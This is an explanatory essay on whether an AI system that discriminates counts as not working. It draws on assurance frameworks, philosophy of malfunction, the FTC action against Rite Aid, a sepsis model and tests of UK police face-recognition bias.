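# Does an AI system that discriminates fail to work? The relation between AI assurance and AI ethics

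## What it means for an AI system to work, and what assurance and ethical review do

AI assurance is the work of gathering and presenting evidence that an AI system does what it should. AI ethics concerns whether what the system does is morally acceptable. People in both fields deal with discrimination, but they disagree about whether a system that discriminates is broken or works but does wrong.

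A hypothetical bank uses an AI tool to check new customers' identity documents. The tool marks each document as genuine or suspect, and the bank turns away anyone whose document is marked suspect. A thousand people apply, all with genuine documents. Nine hundred belong to the country's ethnic majority, and the tool is right about 873 of them (97%). The other hundred belong to a minority, and the tool is right about 77 of them. It is right about 950 of the thousand applicants overall, so the bank can truthfully report an accuracy of 95%.

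The 50 errors affect 27 majority applicants and 23 minority applicants. The false positive rate (the share of people who should not be flagged who are flagged anyway) is 3% for the majority and 23% for the minority, so a minority applicant is nearly eight times as likely to be wrongly refused. Overall accuracy does not show this difference, since a tool that was right about 95% of each group would also make 50 errors. If the developer raised accuracy for the majority to 99% and did nothing for the minority, overall accuracy would rise to 96.8% even though the gap between the groups had grown.

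Whether the tool works depends on what it was meant to do. It meets a contract that asked for 95% accuracy, but if the bank wanted honest people to be able to open accounts, it fails almost a quarter of one group. A lawyer might see a possible case of disparate impact, which means a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intention (European law calls it indirect discrimination). This can happen even if the tool holds no record of ethnicity. Unequal error rates alone do not settle the legal question, because a court would also ask why the bank used the tool.

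### What assurance establishes

Engineers normally divide the question of whether a system works into verification and validation. Verification is checking that the system meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. Validation is checking that the system serves the purpose people want it for, which the specification may have missed.

The bank's tool passes verification against a specification that requires 95% overall, but it may still fail validation. If the specification had required at least 90% in every ethnic group, the same tool with the same errors would have failed verification. The only difference is whether somebody wrote the treatment of groups into the requirements, and it is not obvious whether doing so is engineering or ethics.

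All thousand documents in the example were genuine, so the test also doesn't measure how well the tool detects forgeries. A tool that accepted every document would have scored 100%. A usable specification needs a limit on each kind of error, and to set those limits someone has to decide how many honest customers the bank may turn away to stop one forger. So even a requirement that doesn't mention ethnicity contains a judgement about who should bear the harm from mistakes.

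Assurance means providing grounds for justified confidence that a system does what it should without unacceptable risk. It draws on verification and validation, and the people who need the confidence are usually not those who built the system. According to *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the British government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), testing produces evidence, evaluation helps to interpret it, and assurance provides confidence that the system is ready. Assurers often set out their reasoning as an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. For the bank, the top claim might be that the tool separates genuine documents from forged ones at an acceptable risk. Narrower claims about matters such as accuracy and security would support it, each with its own evidence. The assurance case requires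 evidence of how the tool performs for each group only if it includes a claim about that performance.

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term "assurance" to accountancy, from which it spread to cyber security and quality management. Much of the method, however, comes from safety engineering. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, takes its definitions of hazard, mishap and risk from the American military's system safety standard, and also draws on standards for machinery and medical devices.

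AI assurance inherits from safety engineering a long-standing concern for people other than the buyer. A safety engineer would not pass a press that stamps perfect parts but crushes the operator's hand. The harms considered were mostly physical, however, and Kapusta and colleagues remark that much of the older literature does not address risks that cause no direct physical harm to people. They replace the military standard's list of harms with a wider definition: any undesirable impact on individuals, property, the environment, society or the mission. This definition covers a wrongly refused bank account, so discrimination can enter an assurance case as one more risk, without being labelled an ethical issue.

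### How governments define it

Official definitions differ in how explicitly they include norms. Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". This definition contains no moral term, but calling a risk "unacceptable" is a judgement that depends on somebody's standard. The neighbouring definition of the assurance *process* includes applying the department's ethical principles throughout the system's life.

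In its 2024 guide, the UK government defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the *trustworthiness* of AI systems. The guide ties assurance to five regulatory principles, including fairness, and counts bias audits and impact assessments among its techniques. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) keeps this definition, while the minister's foreword describes AI "working as intended". An example in the roadmap shows that this phrase can cover bias. The British Standards Institution runs a testing service that offers independent verification that a system performs "as intended", and one of the technical standards behind the service is for measuring bias.

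According to the Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), assurance should let governments understand the expected benefits of AI, identify and reduce risks, ensure lawful use, understand whether the AI is "operating as expected", and demonstrate with evidence that its use is safe and responsible. Operating as expected and responsible use are therefore separate aims of assurance in the framework, which is based on eight ethics principles.

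None of these governments limits assurance to performance. Where they use "as intended" or "as expected" alone, they don't specify whose intentions or expectations count, and theories of artefacts disagree about this. The definitions are good evidence of what officials want assurers to do, but weak evidence of what "working" means, because a government can combine two different things in one job for convenience.

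### What an ethical review examines

Ethical review means judging whether a system's purpose, design and effects are morally acceptable. An organisation may give the task to a board, an ethicist or the writers of an impact assessment. The UK government describes an algorithmic impact assessment as a way to anticipate a system's effects on the environment, equality, human rights and data protection, among other things. The Australian Government's eight principles are fairly representative of what ethical review covers: wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision) and accountability. Reliability is also the main concern of assurance, which covers fairness too, so the two kinds of review overlap.

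What a reviewer needs to know about the machine depends on which kind of ethics she applies. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti 2025) describes one kind that compares a system's tasks and goals with moral commitments that exist independently of it, such as human rights. The task is the output itself, such as a classification, and the goal is the effect in the world which that output serves, such as deciding on mortgages. Either can be objectionable. A reviewer of this kind might ask whether the bank should demand such documents at all, what happens to a person without an account, and how a refused applicant can appeal. She can ask all of this without examining how the software works.

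Ratti describes another kind of AI ethics, which examines how a system works internally. Its practitioners see unfair outputs as failures of design and look for remedies in the training data, the learning procedure or the model. For the bank's tool, they would break down the errors by group, find out what the training data lacked, and retrain the tool. A tester would do much the same, so the claim that ethics and assurance are separate kinds of work is far more plausible for the first kind of ethics than for this one.

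### Two ways of malfunctioning

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of malfunction. An artefact dysfunctions when it does not do what it is supposed to do, and misfunctions when it does but also has unintended, undesirable effects. The paper's example of a misfunction is a film camera that took good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer, so its maker recalled it. A camera with a jammed shutter would be dysfunctional.

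Floridi and colleagues prefer to call harmlessness a constraint on how a camera performs its function, rather than part of the function. One might object that a camera is supposed to take pictures *without hurting anyone*, so the hot camera fails at its function like the jammed one. They reply that an artefact could do endless kinds of harm, so a statement of its function that had to exclude them all could never be complete.

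The reply is strong against an open-ended ban on all bad effects, but weaker against a single norm that can be stated in advance. For example, "accuracy of at least 90% in every ethnic group" is a definite requirement that a tester can check. The wording of the specification will not settle whether such a requirement describes the tool's function or constrains it, which is the same puzzle as before.

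The bank's tool has either a dysfunction or a misfunction, depending on how its function is defined. Suppose its function is to tell whether each applicant's document is genuine. Floridi and colleagues count an artefact as dysfunctional when it is less reliable or less effective than one can justifiably expect. If comparable tools reach 95% accuracy for everybody, 77% for one group of users falls short, so the tool is dysfunctional for that group. Now suppose its function is to screen the bank's applicants with 95% accuracy overall. It does so, and the uneven distribution of errors is a side effect, which makes it a misfunction.

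Other cases are easier to classify. Lopez (2021), in *Bias does not equal bias*, separates bias that makes data depart from reality, which developers can in theory repair, from "societal bias", where the data correctly depict an unequal society. Her main case is a system that Austria's public employment service announced in 2018 to sort unemployed people by their predicted chances of finding work. The published method deducted points for being female, and people with the lowest predicted chances were to lose access to some forms of support. If women do find jobs less easily, a model that predicts this is accurate, and better data would not remove the disadvantage it passes on. Lopez does not use the terms dysfunction and misfunction, but data that misrepresent a group suggest dysfunction, and an accurate prediction with an unjust effect suggests misfunction. However, a misfunction must be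 unintended, so if the makers want or plan for the disadvantage, the system is not malfunctioning in either sense.

Not every bad side effect counts as a misfunction. Petrol cars pollute, but nobody calls them faulty for that, while an oven that scorches the kitchen floor is clearly faulty. Floridi and colleagues argue that the difference is whether the side effect can be avoided, since other ovens cook without damaging floors. A type of artefact misfunctions if using it typically produces a side effect that gives people a reason not to use it, and if comparable artefacts with the same function could in principle avoid that effect. These alternatives must be about as useful and available without extraordinary effort. They add that people may come to see exhaust fumes as a malfunction as clean vehicles spread.

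Under this test, whether the bank's tool misfunctions depends, oddly, on what other tools are on the market. If every document checker did badly with the minority's documents, the gap would be regrettable but not a misfunction. If a rival then sold a tool without the gap, the bank's tool would count as misfunctioning, even though its code had not changed. An assurer can apply this standard, since comparing a tool with the available alternatives is a practical task. But the harm to the 23 people refused an account is the same in both cases. Whether that harm was avoidable may settle whether the tool is faulty without settling whether the bank wrongs its customers by using it.

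Floridi and colleagues also claim that software cannot dysfunction at all. A worn starter motor may perform worse than others of its model, but every copy of a program runs the same design. If a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes code that adds them, every copy adds correctly, and the mistake is the programmer's. Inspecting individual copies of an AI tool that discriminates will therefore not find the fault, which lies in the specification, the training data or the design. We can still call the tool dysfunctional by comparing it with document checkers in general, much as Floridi and colleagues allow for a camera model that never takes a picture. They also recommend asking whether an algorithm satisfies its specification (verification) and whether the specification fulfils the designer's intention (validation).

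### Three questions and three views

Disputes about whether a discriminatory AI system works often conflate separate questions. The conceptual question is whether discrimination is part of what "not working" means. Ferrario's *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) offers grounds for saying that it is. Ferrario holds that an AI system's identity depends partly on its technical function, such as predicting credit risk, and on its trustworthiness. He calls trustworthiness a "normatively rich" property, made up of the capabilities a system must maintain to function correctly in its context. If non-discrimination is one of those capabilities, a system that loses it no longer functions correctly. A defender of the camera analogy would reject that condition and count non-discrimination among the constraints instead.

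Testing an AI system for discrimination is partly arithmetic. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, the testing framework for British public bodies, gives an example in which a model misses 5% of the cases it should catch in one group and 9% in another. Counting the misses requires no moral theory, but choosing to compare error rates by group and judging a gap of four percentage points too wide both require some kind of reason. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that the choice of a fairness measure for an impact assessment needs to be justified by what the concept of fairness ought to do for people, such as promoting social harmony and trust. That choice can decide whether a system is judged discriminatory. Ratti recounts that in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, one side accused the other of measuring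 discrimination with the wrong notion of fairness.

Organisations also have to decide whether the same people should do both assurance and ethical review. The British testing framework lists "functional suitability", fairness and ethical compliance separately, each with its own tests (an ethics panel may review the last), but includes them all in one assurance scheme. At the Pentagon, ethics reviews and performance tests have traditionally run in isolation from each other, according to Kapusta and colleagues.

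Answering one of these questions does not commit anyone to an answer to the others. A manager at the bank may think the tool works even though it discriminates, and still give both checks to one team because both rely on evidence from the same thousand test cases. Her colleague may think a tool that discriminates does not work, and still want an outside ethics board because he does not trust the supplier's testers to report discrimination.

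On the conceptual question and the order of inquiry, people take three main positions.

- **The separable view.** Whether a system works can be settled without settling whether it is ethical. The bank's tool works if it meets its specification, and the burden on the minority is a further matter for ethical review.
- **The inseparable view.** No adequate account of "working" leaves out norms such as non-discrimination. A tool that wrongly refuses 23 out of 100 people in one group does not work, whatever its average.
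- **The function-first view.** The two questions differ, and whether the system works must be asked first. Before anyone debates who bears the tool's errors, somebody should find out whether it can tell a forged document from a genuine one.

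## The argument that working comes before ethics

Raji, Kumar and colleagues make the case for the function-first view in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They argue that many AI systems in use do not work, and that people who debate the ethics of AI tend to overlook this. One of their examples is MIDAS, an algorithm that the state of Michigan used to look for fraud in unemployment claims. It falsely flagged over 20,000 cases. Brian Russell, one of the people accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Raji and colleagues want somebody to ask whether the algorithm can recognise fraud before turning to ethical questions such as whether a state should automate accusations of fraud at all, or whether the accusations fall more heavily on some groups.

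### Why a broken product needs no weighing

The argument starts from what Raji and colleagues call the functionality assumption, the unspoken belief that AI products work as advertised. Sellers have an obvious reason to encourage this belief, but Raji and colleagues find it among critics too. They cite a survey that found few AI ethics guidelines acknowledged that AI might not work as advertised. Guidelines about trust, for instance, mostly concern how to get the public to trust AI, not how to make it reliable enough to deserve trust. Exceptions include the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for AI in medical software, which strongly emphasize performance.

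The assumption especially weakens work on fairness. Researchers who seek the best balance between fairness and accuracy assume that the model was accurate, or at least useful, before they adjusted it. One early method removes disparate impact from a model while preserving the order in which it ranks people, which makes sense only if the original order was right. Suppose the bank replaced its document checker with a coin toss. Every honest applicant, from the majority or the minority, would face the same 50% chance of refusal. The coin would be useless for finding forgeries, but it would pass any test that only compared error rates between groups.

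Raji and colleagues then argue that judging a product that works means weighing its benefits against its harms, but judging one that doesn't work is "no longer a matter of pros and cons". If a product has no benefit, any harm is enough to condemn it, and nobody needs to measure the harm or agree on how much it matters. This argument is attractive in practice because people who disagree deeply about fairness may still agree that a fraud detector should detect fraud. Testing whether it does is also often easier than making a moral argument, and the result is often harder to dispute.

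However, the shortcut applies only to products with no benefit, and many faulty products have some. If the bank's tool stops some forgeries, the bank must still do the weighing it hoped to skip before it can reject the tool.

A product may also fail at its advertised job and still benefit its buyer. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, suspects that employers who screen job applicants with unproven software don't care whether it works, since it cuts costs and gives them a legal defence. He thinks such software harms applicants even if it treats every group alike, because having to perform for a machine is demeaning. Proving that the software works would not obviously resolve that complaint.

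The claim that function must always come first is also doubtful. If a government wanted software to pick out members of a religious minority by their faces so that it could detain them, the project would be wrong whether or not the software worked, and an ethical reviewer could reject it without waiting for test results. Reviewers can therefore reject a system on functional or ethical grounds alone. Starting with function is often more efficient, because a failed test can make a long ethical argument unnecessary.

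### How AI systems fail

Raji and colleagues challenged the functionality assumption using a database of AI incidents and controversies that journalists help compile. They kept 283 of over 800 cases, all from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology was regarded as AI, machine learning or "data-driven" and its failure had caused the reported harm. They labelled each case with a cause of failure, then revised and merged the labels over several rounds into a taxonomy with four main groups.

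| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No system could do the job, because the idea behind it is unsound or the necessary data do not exist | Researchers at Harrisburg University announced in 2020 that they could infer "criminality" from a person's face |
| Engineering failures | Developers design or build the system badly, or leave out safety features | Idaho limited disabled people's Medicaid support with a formula whose makers had thrown out two-thirds of their records, largely because of data errors |
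| Post-deployment failures | The system meets conditions, attacks or uses that its developers did not prepare for | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face recognition searches |
| Communication failures | Somebody overstates or misdescribes what the system can do | ScaleFactor sold software that it said could replace accountants, while human accountants did most of the work |

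These numbers do not measure how often AI fails, because such a database collects cases where something went wrong or caused a controversy and leaves out the systems that ran without incident. To filter the cases, Raji and colleagues had to judge which harms came from a failure of the technology, so they needed some idea of failure before they developed their taxonomy.

### Whether function can exclude ethics

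Raji and colleagues consider three definitions of functionality and accept none. Fitness for the intended use is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the vendor's claims is also incomplete, because a vendor can choose a specification that does not solve the customer's problem (a failure of validation). They reject "meeting stakeholder expectations" as too broad because it would mix wider ethical concerns with performance. Having found no precise definition, they use the taxonomy instead.

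The function-first view depends on rejecting the third definition, that working means meeting people's expectations. Under that definition, if the people affected expect a system not to discriminate, a discriminatory system does not work. Nobody could then settle whether a system works before turning to ethics. The function-first view therefore needs a definition of function that leaves out at least some ethics.

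The taxonomy, however, depends on a good deal of ethical judgement. Raji and colleagues write that design choices, such as whether to prioritise catching the guilty over sparing the innocent, "are normative". Their example is a British scandal over English tests for foreign students. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find candidates who had sent somebody else to sit the exam. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, and the Home Office started cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Raji and colleagues call this a design failure because far more effort went into finding cheats than into protecting the falsely accused. An official who cared only about catching cheats could reply that the system worked, so calling it a failure depends on a judgement about how much wrongful accusations matter.

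Raji and colleagues also treat the lack of a working appeals process as a missing safety feature, though a lawyer might call it a denial of due process. They count a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, among the implementation failures, partly because it "discriminated against under-represented demographics".

So the boundary between function and ethics does not hold as a line between facts and values. It might hold as a line between norms that belong to the task itself, such as how many false accusations a cheating detector may make, and norms about whether anyone should undertake the task or what a just society would look like. On this reading, a face recognition system that keeps mistaking Black customers for strangers fails at recognising faces, and the unequal errors are a symptom of that failure. The Austrian model that marked down women's job prospects,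 perhaps accurately, does not fail in this way. Some discrimination would then count as a failure to work and some would not, a position between the inseparable and separable views.

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) offer validity as a more definite concept for the first kind of norm. They borrow it from the social sciences, where a measurement is valid if it captures what researchers mean to measure, and use it to ask whether a predictive algorithm is justified at all.

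### Holding developers to their promises

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, connect fairness to function in another way. They study systems in which decisions about people are based on machine-learning predictions of their futures. A college that admits applicants according to their predicted first-year grades has such a system, but one that admits everyone above a fixed test score does not. They found 47 possible examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS, which predicts reoffending. The developers commonly promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues argue that a system must at least keep these promises to be legitimate, and that this whole class of systems "fails on its own terms".

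Their seven objections include the following. A correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. For example, a court that sets high bail because a tool predicts reoffending may make reoffending more likely. Developers often have to predict a proxy, such as arrests instead of crimes. The people in the training data differ from the people the system will judge. Individual lives are hard to predict with any method. People learn to game the system. A proper appeals process uses up much of the time that automation saved.

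The remaining objection concerns fairness, and part of it is mathematical. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A tool finds 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do go on to reoffend. In the first group it flags 375 people, 75 of them wrongly. In the second it flags 150, 30 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is 75 out of 500 (15%) in the first group and 30 out of 800 (just under 4%) in the second. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet people in the first who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to be flagged. Unless the tool makes no false accusations, its developers can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up either the equal detection rates or the equal reliability of the flags. Developers therefore cannot keep a promise of fairness in every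 sense, but Wang and colleagues note that those who promise fairness rarely say how they define it.

Wang and colleagues report concrete or partial evidence for each of the 56 combinations of system and objection. The partial evidence is sometimes thin. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, all seven ratings rest on similar systems or on Wang and colleagues' own analysis. They attribute the thin evidence to secrecy and a lack of research, and conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it. They are more lenient when the stakes are low, such as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday.

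A developer can hardly object to a standard it set for itself. But the standard covers only what the developer promised, so a company that advertised only speed could discriminate without failing on its own terms. Raji and colleagues rejected the vendor's claims as a definition of functionality for much the same reason. In the abstract of the journal version of their paper, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write that "normative concerns" cause these systems to fail on their own terms, which brings them close to the inseparable view, at least for systems sold as fair.

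### The case against Rite Aid

Raji and colleagues also argue that "where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find." In their view, algorithmic discrimination raises hard legal questions, while regulators have long experience with defective products. They point to agencies including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers against deceptive and unfair business practices. Eighteen months after their paper was published, the FTC took action against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters.

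Rite Aid's cameras compared customers with a database of at least tens of thousands of people and alerted staff to any match. In a December 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, a single entry in the database set off over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores across the country. Acting on false matches, staff followed customers, ordered them out or called the police, and once searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid never tested the system's accuracy before deploying it, even though the first supplier had disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification in its contract.

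The evidence about race was less direct. According to the FTC, Rite Aid never checked whether accuracy varied by race, and the complaint contains no error rates for different groups. The FTC relied on the confidence scores the system gave its matches. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low scores, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. The FTC inferred that the system was "more likely to generate false positives" in those areas, and stated this as fact in its press release. The complaint also concerned where Rite Aid used the system. White people were the largest group around some 80% of its stores, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not.

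The FTC accused Rite Aid of unfairness under Section 5 of the FTC Act for failing to take reasonable steps against the risk of harm from false matches. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC brought a separate charge over data security, but none under discrimination law. *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, nevertheless describes the case as the FTC's first Section 5 enforcement action based on alleged algorithmic bias.

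The case supports the legal claim up to a point. The FTC needed no new law on AI, and it could act without proving that the system made more mistakes about Black customers. But its legal test includes weighing harms against benefits. The complaint covers this in one sentence, which suggests that the weighing is easy when a failure is bad enough, but still required. Much of the alleged fault also lay with the company, which used blurry pictures and barely trained its staff. The FTC had the authority to act but did not act quickly. By its account, the system was in use from 2012 to 2020, and Rite Aid stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent. Zboraj reported in *Rite Aid Banned From Using Facial Recognition as Part of FTC Settlement* that Rite Aid disagreed with the face recognition allegations. Because the company settled, no trial tested them.

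Officials treated error and discrimination as compatible descriptions of Rite Aid's face recognition system. In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, FTC commissioner Bedoya (2023) wrote that the system "malfunctioned frequently and spectacularly" and called the case part of a trend of "algorithmic unfairness". The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. If the company uses such a system again, it must run a single programme that tests for both inaccuracy and bias by race, sex, age and disability, and it must shut the system down if it cannot control the risks.

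### What has changed since 2022

The cases that Raji and colleagues collected date from 2012 to 2021, and AI systems are now far more capable. People still cite the paper as evidence about current systems. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, cited it for the claim that AI systems in many cases "fail profoundly at even basic tasks". The older cases cannot establish that claim about current systems.

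The sepsis model shows how the argument changes when a system improves. Epic, a maker of hospital software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. One measure of such a model is the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing would score 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 from outside tests of the first version, so it was worse than chance in one setting and good in another. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the first version with its successor over 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one,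 and did better on every measure at every site.

Nobody could now dismiss the sepsis model as a product that does not work. Yet when Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had the condition. A hospital has to decide whether earlier treatment for some patients is worth the staff time spent on false alarms. As systems improve, there will be fewer that Raji and colleagues could reject without weighing benefits against drawbacks.

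Their judgement on loss of control is more dated. They called the fear that people might lose control of a very intelligent system "extremely premature", because a system has to work before it can work too well. This was reasonable to infer from the weak systems they had studied, but it is no reason to dismiss the fear about capable ones. The argument also treats capability and function as the same thing. A system can be very good at carrying out tasks and still not do what its makers intended, which would be a serious failure by the taxonomy's standards.

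The demand for evidence before deployment is still justified, because it does not depend on how many products turn out to be broken. Wong and colleagues found that the score at which the new sepsis model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. They recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. At the time of their study, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

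The category of impossible tasks also still applies to more powerful models, which cannot read criminality in a face or learn from crimes that nobody reported. But objections based only on errors no longer apply once the errors are gone. An accurate system would have spared Rite Aid's customers the false accusations, but the company could still have watched them without telling them, mostly in neighbourhoods where white people were not the largest group. Bedoya saw a "powerful policy argument" that some decisions should not be automated at all, and that argument would still apply to better software.

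## British police face searches that err more often for Black and Asian people

Rite Aid never measured whether its face recognition made more mistakes about some groups than others, so the FTC had to infer it. In Britain, the national measurement institute has tested the face recognition software that police forces across the UK use to search the Police National Database, a shared store of police intelligence. The Home Office, the interior ministry, published the results in December 2025. When the person searched for was not in the database, the software offered a false match far more often if that person was Black or Asian than if they were white. Police chiefs had known of the bias since 2024. They had ordered a setting that greatly reduced it, but reversed the order a month later because the new setting gave them fewer suspects.

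### How one threshold treats groups differently

A search starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, called the probe image, which might come from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media. The software compares it with about 19 million police custody photographs and scores how alike the faces are. The highest-scoring photographs form a candidate list, which leaves out any that score below a threshold. A trained operator looks through the candidates and passes any likely match to the investigating officer, who must look for other evidence before acting. Forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests.

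A face search can fail by missing a person who is in the database, or by listing a stranger when the person is not. Without a minimum similarity score, or threshold, the software would always list somebody. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer but misses more common.

The same threshold applies to everyone, but scores differ between groups. The software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores how close two sets are. If it has learned to tell white faces apart better than Black faces, perhaps because its developers trained it on more white faces, two Black strangers will tend to get a higher score than two white strangers.

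Small differences in these scores can produce large differences in how often searches return false candidates. Suppose that comparisons between strangers average 0.4 in one group and 0.5 in another, and that scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.8 lets through about one comparison in 32,000 in the first group and one in 740 in the second. If each search involves a thousand such comparisons, a false candidate turns up in 3% of searches in the first group and 74% in the second. At a threshold of 0.9, those rates fall to 0.03% and 3%.

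At the higher threshold, the gap between the groups has shrunk from 71 percentage points to 3, but the ratio between their rates has grown from about 24 to more than 100. The gap is the better guide here because it measures how many more searches in every hundred put a stranger under suspicion in one group than in the other. Someone who compared only the ratios could conclude that the higher threshold made the software more biased.

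### What the laboratory found

The software is version 5.5 of FaceVACS-DBScan, made by Cognitec. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers used pictures of 401 volunteers. The volunteers were either actors and extras from agencies or young police cadets, and their pictures included custody-style portraits, snapshots and selfies. The testers searched for these faces among roughly 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police. Those photographs were split evenly between Asian, Black and white women and men.

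In 3,513 searches, the database held a photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them, so it can find people of every group when their photographs are in the database. In another 3,914 searches, the testers left the volunteer's photograph out, so any candidate above the threshold was a false match. The false positive rate here is the share of these searches that returned at least one such candidate.

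| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

False matches varied with sex and age as well as ethnicity. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, while the rates for Asian women and men did not differ significantly. The system also produced more false matches for volunteers under 42 than for older ones. A tester who compared only men with women, or only Black people with white people, would have missed how much higher the rate was for Black women.

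The difference between white volunteers and the others at 0.8 is far too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, which is what we would expect if a single white volunteer had produced all the false matches in that group. One more or one fewer such volunteer would greatly change the ratio between the groups' rates.

At 0.9, the strictest setting, the false matches disappeared for everyone, but the software missed people in some groups more often than in others. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones, and these differences were also statistically significant.

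We can't infer from these rates how often the software errs in police work. Most of the test photographs were better than a typical CCTV still, and the real database is about a hundred times larger, so there are many more chances for a stranger to resemble the suspect. The test is much better evidence about differences between groups.

A false match puts at risk someone whose photograph is in the police database, usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the suspect. Using a threshold of 0.7 and the test's evenly balanced database, the National Physical Laboratory estimated who these people would be if the suspects police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people arrested. White men made up about 69% of the arrests but 29% of the false top candidates. Asian men made up 7% of the arrests and 27% of the false top candidates, while Black women made up 1% of the arrests and 9% of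 the false top candidates. The laboratory also warned that the mix of people police search for can affect the result more than the software's bias does. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the police database includes large numbers of people who were never charged with a crime.

### A fairer setting that lasted a month

The Home Office did not mention the change of threshold when it published the results. Wilding and Boffey reconstructed it in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates policing across forces. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier review by the same laboratory. The NPCC then ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that gave a possible match fell from 56% to 14%.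 At 25,000 searches a month, that would be 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. Forces complained, and the NPCC reversed its order the following month. According to the documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office's summary gives a success rate of over 99% at the police setting when the person is in the database. Compared with the laboratory's figures, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are plain. The Home Office still describes the software as more likely to list some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

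The fall from 56% to 14% is much steeper than in the laboratory, where raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the success rate only from 99% to 92%. One explanation is poor image quality. A blurred CCTV still gets a lower score even against the right person, so a strict threshold rejects many correct matches, and the laboratory noted that the threshold may need adjusting to the quality of the images. But many of the lost leads may also have been false, because a search counted as a "possible match" if it returned any candidates, even if none was the right person. To find out how many correct matches the higher threshold loses, police would have to follow up a sample of leads from both settings and count how many were correct.

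### Which setting works, and for whom

Police argue that a search only gives officers a lead, so a wrong candidate may waste just a few minutes, while a missed one may leave a violent offender free. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took around fourteen days without the software and typically minutes with it. It also describes a man who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Face recognition helped police arrest him within 48 hours, and he was jailed for life. Two people check every match before anyone acts on it, and by November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches. A defender could add that detectives without the software would rely more on witnesses and on colleagues who think they recognise a face, and nobody has measured the racial bias of those methods as carefully.

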